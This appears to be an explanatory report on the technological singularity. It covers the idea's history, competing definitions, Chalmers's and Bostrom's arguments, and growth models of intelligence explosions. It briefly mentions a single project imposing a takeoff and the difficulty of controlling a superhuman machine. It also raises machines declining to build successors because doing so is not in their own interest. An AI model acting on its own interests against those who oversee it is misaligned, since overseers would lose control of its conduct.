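# The technological singularity: what it is, whether it is plausible, and whether anyone could plan or impose it

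## What is meant by the technological singularity?

The technological singularity is a conjectured point after which technology changes too fast for people to predict or control. Most accounts start from artificial intelligence (AI). If machines could do the work of designing better machines, progress would no longer have to wait for human researchers. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1950s and still disagree about whether it could happen, partly because the word "singularity" is used for at least three separate claims and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

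### Where the term comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value, as in division by zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where the known laws of physics stop working. The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to apply it to history, though the evidence is a single sentence in an obituary. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation with him about technology, which was advancing faster and faster and seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, life could not carry on in its familiar form. Ulam doesn't mention intelligent machines there, and he was summarising from memory, though later writers often print it as von Neumann's own words.

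In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the British statistician I. J. Good wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow, leading either to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he called this an "intelligence explosion". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century. Using another writer's estimate of what the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth to the world, he valued the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but was uncertain whether that value would be positive or negative.

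Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, applied the word "singularity" to the creation of machines more intelligent than people. He later recalled that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The earliest printed example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is his column in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. He wrote there that once people create intelligences greater than their own, the world will pass beyond our understanding. He concluded that an author can no longer write a realistic story set more than a century ahead, unless a nuclear war has held progress back.

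Ten years later he turned the column into an argument, in a talk at a symposium that NASA sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, an essay better known as *The Coming Technological Singularity*, defined the event as "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Its cause would be the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and he saw four ways to get there:

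- Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

Every route except the biological one depends heavily on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his date largely on how steadily hardware had improved. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and a prediction of "within thirty years" can't be proved wrong if the starting date keeps moving.

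Vinge also distinguished his idea from von Neumann's. Von Neumann seemed to him to have had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would only get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil then made the term famous and changed its meaning again. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He attributes this to a general tendency of technology to speed up, which he calls the law of accelerating returns and finds in chips, gene sequencing and the spread of the internet. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he expects human-level AI by 2029 and keeps his 2005 date for the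 singularity, around 2045. By 2045, he expects, people will be extending their brains with artificial neurons in the cloud. While Vinge had written that the human era would end, Kurzweil thinks that people will merge with the machines and improve their own minds quickly enough to keep up.

### Exponential growth and its faster relatives

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. Kurzweil illustrates this with a lake where the lily pads double in number every few days. For months the owner sees only small patches. He goes on holiday when the pads cover less than 1 percent of the water, and returns a few weeks later to find the lake covered and the fish dead. Seven doublings were enough to cover the lake because they multiplied the pads by 128.

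People who reason from recent experience tend to expect linear growth, so exponential growth surprises them. But an exponential curve has no singularity in the mathematical sense. The quantity is finite at every date and grows at a constant percentage rate. Kurzweil accepts this and uses "singularity" as a metaphor for the growth he expects, which would be so steep that it looks vertical to unenhanced humans.

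Growth is super-exponential when the percentage rate itself keeps rising. Some curves of this kind do blow up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who wrote about the singularity from the 1990s on, gave the standard toy example in a letter to a computing magazine, which Yudkowsky (2001) reposted to a mailing list. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that computers then take over the research. Machines that are twice as fast need half the time for the next doubling, so the steps take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on. The sum is

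2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so the speed exceeds any given number before the four years are up. This is a finite-time singularity. It is a property of the model, since real computers would reach physical limits long before then. Yudkowsky wrote that he and others had speculated along these lines only "half-seriously".

The example depends entirely on the generation time, which is the time between one system and the successor it helps to build. If the generation time is always two years, the result is plain exponential growth. If it gets longer because each advance takes more research effort than the last (economists call this diminishing returns to research), growth may slow even though machines are doing the work.

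In his letter, Yudkowsky objected to the confused use of the word "singularity." By 2000, people were applying it to any graph that went to infinity, including a curve fitted to world population that reached infinity in 2029 and had nothing to do with intelligence.

### Three claims under one name

Yudkowsky (2007) offers the most useful way to sort out the meanings. He divides talk of the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

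Kurzweil's school of accelerating change starts from the observation that technology helps produce more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In the strong version, the acceleration follows curves so smooth that one can predict when particular inventions, including AI, will arrive. Someone could believe all of this without expecting machines ever to take over engineers' jobs or the result to be baffling. A planner at a chip company, for example, might expect computing to get cheaper on schedule because human engineers use current computers to design better ones.

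The event horizon school, which is Vinge's, concerns whether we can predict the future. (The event horizon of a black hole is the boundary from behind which no light reaches an observer.) Human brains have produced all social and technical progress so far, and a future shaped by better minds would differ from ours in kind. The strong claim is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable, because anyone who could work out what a superhuman mind will do would have to be at least as clever. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. To know where it would move, you would have to play at its level. Deep Blue also shows how someone can hold this view without believing that machines will design their successors or speed up progress. It played moves that its builders could not have foreseen, but it designed no successor and sped up nothing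 outside chess. A person might expect all superhuman machines to be like that, and to arrive slowly. The chess example counts somewhat against the strong claim, though, because a spectator who cannot guess a single move can still guess who will win.

Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky holds this view himself. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process reaches superintelligence. Someone could accept this and still think that technology has advanced in irregular spurts, with periods of stagnation, rather than along a smooth curve, and that the feedback loop will start after one unforeseeable breakthrough.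 The same person might also think the outcome is predictable in the way that matters most, because a machine with a known goal will pursue that goal.

A superintelligence is a machine that far surpasses the best humans in practically every intellectual activity, which is close to what Good meant by "ultraintelligent". Speed alone may not make a machine superintelligent. Vinge distinguished a mind like ours that runs faster from one that is better in kind, and asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight.

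Recursive self-improvement is the feedback loop in which AI does part or all of the work of making better AI. It does not require a single program that rewrites its own code. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three such loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip technology or increases chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because it only involves training new models, while making more chips requires building factories.

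The core claims support one another, as Yudkowsky observed, but the strong claims conflict. Anyone who extends today's hardware trends to 2099 is predicting what happens after superhuman minds appear, which the strong event horizon claim rules out. They are also assuming that progress will keep its present pace after machines take over the research, which the strong explosion claim denies. Writers still conflate the three meanings, and Yudkowsky's own institute has done so. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues introduce "the Singularity" as a later name for Good's explosion and cite both Vinge and Kurzweil for it. So when several technology executives announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun, listeners first had to work out which meaning they intended.

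### Four questions about planning

"Can anyone plan a singularity?" is just as ambiguous. It could mean any of these:

- Could someone cause one on purpose?
- Could anyone prevent it or slow it down?
- Could people control it while it was happening?
- Could they prepare for it beforehand?

In this report, imposing a singularity means that one actor or a small group deliberately brings it about for everyone without the consent of the rest. A project that all the world's governments had agreed to would be deliberate but not imposed. Imposition is easiest to picture in a local takeoff, where an intelligence explosion happens inside one project and leaves the rest of the world behind. It is much harder to picture with accelerating change, which results from the work of millions of people and which no single actor can trigger.

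Even if nobody could bring about a singularity by design, that would be little comfort, because one might still happen by accident. Vinge expected the event that triggered it to surprise even the researchers involved, and he imagined them protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters.

A government or company might be able to start an intelligence explosion but have no way to control it. Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine built early because he thought human survival depended on it, but he added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

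Preventing the singularity and controlling it are also separate problems. The usual proposal short of a ban is pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI ability grows without ending its development. Pacing would give people more time, but whether anyone could use it to make the machines controllable is a separate technical problem. Vinge believed that competition made the singularity unstoppable, but he still thought people had some influence over how it went. He wrote that small things set off even the largest avalanche and that we are free to establish the initial conditions, though it may not be clear which nudge is the right one.

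People can prepare for an event they can neither prevent nor control, such as an earthquake. Doubting that they could control it can even be a reason to prepare sooner. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a chapter from a futurist book, argues that there is no time to lose in managing the technologies that could lead to superintelligence, and that once superintelligence existed, it would probably be too late to react.

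## How is an intelligence explosion supposed to follow from smarter machines?

Good needed only three sentences of his 1965 paper to argue for an intelligence explosion. Written out as steps, Good's argument goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
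4. Its successors would do the same in turn, and would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. For the fourth, Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but gave no further reason. The philosopher David Chalmers offered an argument for it in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose people designed the first smarter-than-human machine. It could design a better machine than the best one people could design. Since people could design the first machine, it could therefore design one better than itself. The same reasoning would apply to its successor.

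That leaves open how much better each machine would be and how long the work would take. Good's definition also has a gap, because it compares the machine with one person at a time. Large teams design modern computers, and a machine that outdid every member of a team might still achieve less than the team. But its owner could run many copies of it.

The most direct evidence for Good's argument would be a machine that designs a better designer than itself, followed by a successor that does the same, with people contributing nothing new. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a sceptical paper, argues that no AI architecture has ever shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement without human direction. Even when models play against themselves or evolve in a loop, people define which changes are possible and what counts as success. If the paper is right, the most direct evidence was missing in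 2025. That isn't strong evidence against Good, because his claim is about machines that design better than any person, and weaker machines could fail to keep improving themselves even if he was right.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers wanted people who reject the conclusion to have to name the premise they reject, so he rebuilt Good's argument in a stricter form. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is his term for superintelligence, a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument is then:

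1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

Each line of the argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. In 2010, Chalmers thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

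Chalmers's main argument for the premise that there will be AI rests on brain emulation, a simulation detailed enough to reproduce roughly how a brain behaves. If the brain is a machine and people will one day be able to emulate it, they will be able to make AI. Some philosophers reply that an emulation might behave intelligently and still have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answers that if Penrose is right, engineers could build machines that use those processes too.

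Chalmers also argued that because evolution, a blind process, produced human intelligence, people who can plan ahead should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that only intelligent beings can ask how hard intelligence is to produce, however rarely evolution produces them, so our own existence may be weak evidence of the difficulty. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 answer to 26 commentaries, Chalmers accepted that such doubts leave the argument from evolution in a secondary role.

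The step from AI to AI+ depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible. Brain emulation isn't either, because past a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer. Programming and machine learning look more promising, since engineers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm after it first works. Even if emulation came first, fast emulated researchers could help find an extendible method.

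*The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) quotes the computer scientist Toby Walsh as objecting that the remark about machine learning makes a common mistake: it confuses the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at that task. The distinction is a good one, but Walsh misapplied it, because people make the improvements in the passage he cites. A small improvement is enough to get from AI to AI+, and human engineers could make it. His distinction matters for the step from AI+ to AI++, where the machines themselves have to be good designers.

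### The proportionality thesis

For that last step, Chalmers assumes that greater intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis. If it holds and the first AI+ is 10 percent more intelligent than its creator, that AI+ can build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. But if each gain is half the previous one (10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent), the machines keep improving forever while their total gain stays small. The table gives the starting system an intelligence of 100.

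| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 |
| 25 | 1,083 | 121.4 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121.4 |

With constant gains, intelligence passes a hundred times the starting level at the 49th generation and has no ceiling, while with halving gains it levels off about 21 percent above the start. Every machine is better than its maker in both cases, so someone who saw only the first generation could not tell which case they were in.

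Gains can also shrink without creating a ceiling. If the first gain were 10 percent and the next ones were a half of that, a third of that, a quarter of that and so on, intelligence would eventually pass any level, but doubling it would take more than 600 generations. So it matters how quickly the gains shrink, as well as whether they do.

Constant gains don't guarantee a fast explosion either. Forty-nine generations would take 98 years at two years each, but about four years at one month each. Chalmers gets from "eventually" to "soon after" by assuming that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than our brains. Like Vinge, he separates speed from intelligence, and either could explode without the other. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, also separates the two and considers whether intelligence has an upper bound. In his reply, Chalmers agreed with Hutter that the boundary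 between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. A being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project's scientists did in years would seem far more intelligent than us, even if it were only faster.

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by pointing out that small differences in design ability among people seem to lead to very large differences in what they design. Alan Turing helped to create the computer, while an average person designs nothing of comparable importance. Chalmers therefore suspects that a 10 percent gain in one generation would lead to a gain of more than 10 percent in the next. The comparison shows that a modest difference in ability can matter enormously. But the thesis concerns how much intelligence a designer can put into the next designer, and a computer of the 1940s was not a more intelligent designer than Turing.

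Chalmers doesn't claim to have proved it. He calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles, and wrote in his reply that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the proportionality thesis. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had focused on it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott came closest, objecting that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers answered that he had ruled this out by stipulating a minimum gain for every generation. That keeps the argument valid, but McDermott's doubt then applies to the premise that each machine could build a successor with at least that gain.

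A teacher in an audience at Berkeley gave Chalmers a good test of the reasoning. A superteacher is someone we have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" should follow, yet nobody expects one. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain sets a limit. The case of machines may differ because their designers don't have to work within a fixed brain. But the teaching argument has the same form as Good's, so the form alone cannot establish that an explosion would happen.

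The best evidence for the thesis would be a series of AI systems in which each did a known share of the work on the next, with the human contribution and the computing power held constant. Researchers could then measure whether the gains continued from one system to the next. A single impressive self-improvement would be consistent with both columns of the table.

### What is the machine getting better at?

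A percentage gain in intelligence means little without a scale. Chalmers concedes that for any scale on which his argument works, there is almost certainly another on which it fails. On a logarithmic scale, for example, the steady 10 percent gains in the table become equal steps, each a smaller percentage gain than the last. So the scale has to match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence closely enough for the conclusion to be interesting.

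One mathematical measure of intelligence seems to rule out an explosion. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) ranks machines by ordinals, which are numbers that continue the counting order past infinity. A machine that designs another would presumably know the new machine's code and know that the new machine's mathematical beliefs are true. Under those assumptions, the designer always ranks above its product. A descending sequence of ordinals must end after finitely many steps, so the chain of machines designing machines must end too. The paper allows that several machines designing together might avoid this limit. The second assumption also usually fails in practice, since an engineer who trains a model by machine learning has its code but no guarantee that everything it believes is true.

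Chalmers also offers a version of his argument that avoids the word "intelligence". It requires an ability that amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more of it is at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it. Programming is a plausible candidate. Increases in that ability must also lead to increases in others that people care about, such as doing science or waging war. Otherwise, an explosion in programming ability would produce systems that are extraordinary at programming but little else. This version is easier to test because researchers can measure programming and scientific work separately, but its conclusion applies only to the abilities that rise together.

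### Chalmers's obstacles and defeaters

Chalmers sorts the ways an explosion could fail to happen into structural obstacles, correlation obstacles and manifestation obstacles.

A structural obstacle exists if no ability amplifies itself enough to produce an intelligence explosion. Human intelligence might already be near the maximum, people might not be quite clever enough to build anything cleverer, or returns might diminish. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the upper limit. He also doubts that designers would get stuck at a local peak, where every small change makes a machine worse, because they can look ahead and try a different design.

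A correlation obstacle means that some ability explodes but the useful ones don't follow. He considers this an open question, though he suspects that enough abilities would follow to make the explosion interesting.

The manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, where the capacity exists and for some reason nobody uses it. Chalmers divides them into two kinds:

- **Situational defeaters** are bad circumstances, such as a global war or a shortage of energy or money. Most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, and this one might too, although he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+.
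- **Motivational defeaters** are reasons not to go ahead. People might lose interest or actively prevent the work. The machines might also decline to build successors, either because people designed them that way or because they see that successors would not be in their interest.

He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely reason for an explosion not to happen. The outcome would then depend partly on what people and machines choose to do, which matters for planning. But he doubts that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he discussed it at the US military academy at West Point, the consensus was that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, since doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

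The qualification about defeaters also makes Chalmers's conclusion weaker than it sounds. "There will be superintelligence, absent defeaters" could be true even if superintelligence never arrives. Chalmers accepts this because he does not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater. Diminishing returns, for example, would not count, so if they prevented the explosion, his argument would be wrong.

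### Bostrom's ratio

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, asked how fast the transition would be in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace summarises his answer in *Superintelligence 6*, her guide to the relevant chapter for an online reading group. It rests on one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort that people and machines put into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If effort rises tenfold while recalcitrance doubles, progress goes five times as fast. If both rise tenfold, the pace stays the same. The rate of progress equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance by definition, since recalcitrance is just the effort that each unit of improvement takes. The disagreement is about how the two quantities would change as machines improve, which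 also determines the shape of the growth curve.

Bostrom expects optimisation power to rise after AI reaches the human level, at first because success attracts money and researchers. After what he calls the crossover, the system's own work drives most of its further improvement, so optimisation power grows with the system's ability.

Recalcitrance depends on the route. It rises steeply for diet and public health because the easy gains come first. It is high for organisations, since the world puts enormous effort into running them better and becomes only a couple of percent more productive each year. Bostrom thinks it could be low for AI, because researchers might find one last missing insight when everything else was in place. They could also buy more hardware, or let a machine that can read absorb the whole internet quickly. He concludes that going from human level to superintelligence would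 probably take between minutes and years, though he does not rule out decades or centuries.

Grace isn't persuaded. She reconstructs the argument in ten steps, some of which the chapter leaves unstated, and especially doubts the assumption that fast progress before the crossover would either become explosive by itself or soon bring the crossover about. For example, if Google made its search engine 10 percent faster to use, and its employees spent half a percent of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05 percent of its working time. Its next improvements would arrive only about 1.0005 times as fast. This is recursive improvement, but the effect would take a very long time to become noticeable. The loop would become strong only if a company supplied most of the inputs to its own work, and few organisations come close to that.

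The reading group also questioned the easy gains that Bostrom expects at the human level. If extra hardware and a huge library of text help so much, developers would probably have used them long before their system reached that level. Language models later supported this point, since companies trained them on large parts of the internet from early on. Such gains are also available only once, whereas an explosion needs improvement to continue.

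More money and attention may not speed up progress as much as Bostrom assumes, either. Grace looked at renewable energy, where public funding rose steeply around 1980, and found surprisingly little relation between the funding and the measures of technical progress, some of which followed almost straight lines. This is a single example, which she chose for convenience, from a field where all the researchers were human, but it suggests that progress need not speed up in proportion to effort.

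So Bostrom's version requires measuring how much more effort each equal gain in ability takes than the one before, and what share of that effort comes from the AI itself. Yudkowsky asks for something similar in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he treats Good's argument as a question about the returns a mind gets from reinvesting its intelligence in improving itself. Without such figures, the ratio can help organise the disagreement but cannot settle it.

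### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues from history that biological evolution and technology both speed up because each stage supplies methods for the next. This acceleration began long before any machine could design another. Technology also accelerates because it attracts more resources as it becomes more cost-effective. Each method, or paradigm, eventually reaches its limits, but then a new one replaces it and growth continues.

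Kurzweil's best evidence is a graph showing how much calculating speed a thousand dollars would buy, based on 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The graph runs from mechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, covers only the fifth of these technologies. The speed a thousand dollars would buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Because the doubling time was shrinking, Kurzweil concluded that growth was faster than exponential.

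He then extends the pattern to technology as a whole. The overall rate of progress doubles every decade, he says, so the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. The arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. If the first decade runs at twice the 2001 rate, the second at four times and so on, the ten decades add up to

20 + 40 + 80 + … + 10,240 = 20,460 years.

The total depends almost entirely on the last few decades, and therefore on the assumption that nothing slows the doubling for a hundred years. It also requires a unit of progress, which is much harder to define than calculations per dollar. Kurzweil counts paradigm shifts, but people can disagree about which inventions qualify.

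In 2010, Chalmers gave a different reason to doubt that such trends can predict when AI will arrive. He thought the main bottleneck was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. If so, cheaper hardware is a poor guide to when a machine will think as well as a person, even if every point on Kurzweil's graph is correct.

Kurzweil's law can at least be tested fairly simply. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and another technology to take over. If he was right about the acceleration, the doubling time of computing power per dollar should have continued to fall below one year. If it stayed level or lengthened, growth in computing was at best exponential, and the claim that it keeps accelerating would need evidence other than the price of computation.

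## What would have to be true for improvement to run away?

Whether improvement runs away depends on how much each gain in ability speeds up the next one, and on how long each round of improvement takes. Most recent models of an intelligence explosion borrow economists' equations for how one gain speeds up the next. Modellers have paid less attention to how long a round takes, though it determines whether a finite-time singularity is possible.

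### What the exponent r does

Let A stand for the ability of an AI system on some numerical scale, leaving aside whether a good scale exists. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the equation that economists usually choose:

growth of A per year = k × A^r

The constant k sets the overall speed, and the exponent r determines how much faster A grows as A increases. Suppose k is 1 and A starts at 1.

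| r | When A doubles, its yearly growth is | Each doubling takes | A after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 2 times as long as the last | 11 |
| ½ | 1.41 times as large | 1.41 times as long as the last | 36 |
| 1 | 2 times as large | as long as the last | about 22,000 |
| 2 | 4 times as large | half as long as the last | none, because A passes every level before the end of year 1 |

A grows linearly if r is 0 and more slowly if r is negative. Growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential if r is between 0 and 1, and exponential if r is 1. With r = 2, the doublings take half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on. These times add up to one year, so the model has a finite-time singularity. Any r above 1 also produces a singularity, though it may take longer. At r = 1.1, each doubling takes only about 7 percent less time than the last, and the singularity comes at year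 10.

In this equation, then, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects A to actually become infinite. Modellers expect the equation to fit for a while and then fail, just as exponential growth stops describing an animal population once overcrowding sets in.

### Where r comes from

The economist Charles Jones introduced an equation for research in 1995 that most of these models now build on:

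growth of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each researcher is. The other two symbols represent two ways in which research yields less than expected.

- λ (lambda) measures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.41 times as fast, because they repeat each other's work and spend time coordinating.
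- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, then each time the technology doubles, its percentage growth rate falls by about 29 percent.

With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β. Whenever ideas get harder to find, this exponent is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential and there is no singularity. Jones explained the steady exponential growth of technology by arguing that the population, and with it the number of researchers, was also growing exponentially.

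Now let AI do the research. Suppose A measures how efficiently an AI system uses its chips. A system that is twice as efficient can run twice as many copies of itself on the same hardware, so the supply of researchers is computing power (C) times efficiency:

L = C × A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

growth of A = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, everything in front of A is a constant, and this equation reduces to the first one with r = 1 + λ − β. r is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, which happens when the extra researchers speed up progress more than the harder ideas slow it down. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, r is 1.2 and each doubling of A takes less time than the last. If β is 0.7 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes longer.

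This is a model of a labour explosion, because A measures the number of copies and not how intelligent each one is. Ord treats it as a rough lower bound, because the machines could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

Yudkowsky's sum, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, rests on a model in which the AI researchers halve the time the next doubling takes each time they double computing speed. Ord credits the model to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985, before Yudkowsky's letter.

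Suppose instead that the time stops shrinking at 3 months, perhaps because nobody can refit a chip factory any faster than that.

| Year | Speed if the time keeps halving | Speed if it stops at 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | none (singularity) | 32 |
| 4.75 | – | 256 |
| 5.75 | – | 4,096 |

From year 3.75 on, speed grows 16-fold a year. That would be far faster than anything in the history of computing, but it is exponential growth, so it never reaches a singularity. The two columns are identical until year 3.75, so nobody could tell from speed measurements up to then which one they were in.

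The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that speed doesn't have to double with each generation for there to be a singularity. Suppose the first round takes 2 years and the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first. The rounds then take 2 years, 6 months, about 12 weeks and so on. They add up to about 3.3 years, so there is a singularity. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the rounds take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity, although a million generations would still fit into 29 years.

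### Ord's theorem

The equation with r treats feedback as continuous, as if every small improvement immediately helped to produce the next. This simplification is harmless for some loops, such as a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker, where the howl rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. But a new AI model can take months to train, and its improvements can't help with the next model until its training is finished.

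Take r = 2 again, where the continuous equation gives a singularity at the end of year 1. Now let the improvements arrive once a year, with A growing by A² each time. The sequence is

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, …

This is much faster than exponential, but each gain is finite, so the total is still finite after any finite number of rounds. Reaching infinity would take infinitely many rounds, which can fit into a limited time only if the rounds keep getting shorter.

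Ord turns this into a theorem. When improvement comes in rounds, A has a finite-time singularity if and only if

1. the generation times add up to a finite total, and
2. the gains in A add up without limit.

He calls the condition on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about infinitely many steps. Meeting one condition easily doesn't make up for failing the other. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n of a year and each round multiplies A by 2^A, which is extremely fast growth. There is still no singularity, because the times 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … have no finite total. Now suppose the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A, so the gains keep getting smaller. This produces a singularity after about a century, because the times have a finite total and the gains don't.

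So if generation time can't fall below some minimum, there can be no singularity. Ord thinks there probably is such a minimum. Some improvement loops take seconds, such as an AI system rewriting its scaffold (the program around the model that gives it tools and instructions). But these loops cover only a small part of what makes a better AI researcher, so he expects their gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Improving the model's training takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

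Under the theorem, explosive growth is by default super-exponential but has no singularity. This happens whenever the gains per round grow more than proportionally with A and the generation time can't fall to zero.

Continuous equations allow this kind of growth too, but only in a narrow band. Ord's example is

growth of A = A × log A

Its solution is a double exponential, in which the number of digits in A grows exponentially. If A starts at 10, it is about 520 after one year, 25 million after two and more than 10^20 after three, but it never becomes infinite. The equation could apply if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity grew in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Ord worked out this form himself, then found that Kurzweil had suggested it in 2003 because Kurzweil couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. In the continuous case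 it is little more than a curiosity, since if log A is replaced with (log A)², A again becomes infinite in a finite time.

The mathematics is not in doubt, but the claim about a minimum generation time is a judgement about engineering. Almost nobody expected growth to reach infinity, so the practical lesson is that growth may stop accelerating long before intelligence nears any ceiling, once the rounds of improvement can't get any shorter.

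### The phases of an explosion

If each round improves A by a constant percentage and the generation time has a minimum, Ord expects an explosion to go through these phases:

1. People do all the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI does more and more of the work, so the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Only this phase is super-exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, at machine speed.
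4. A approaches a ceiling and levels off, so that the whole curve turns out to be S-shaped.

People could not easily tell during such a process which phase came next. Suppose some measure of ability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. Someone who assumed the equation with r would conclude that r was above 1 and predict a singularity. But if the pattern continued, A would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date.

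Ord shows more generally that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the equation. Whether a singularity occurs depends on the whole future course of the gains and the generation times, and strong growth in one period can make up for weak growth in another. He still counts an r above 1 over some range as evidence for an explosion, and an r below 1 as evidence against it. He would also consider whether r is rising or falling and how much further the generation time could shrink, and he suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

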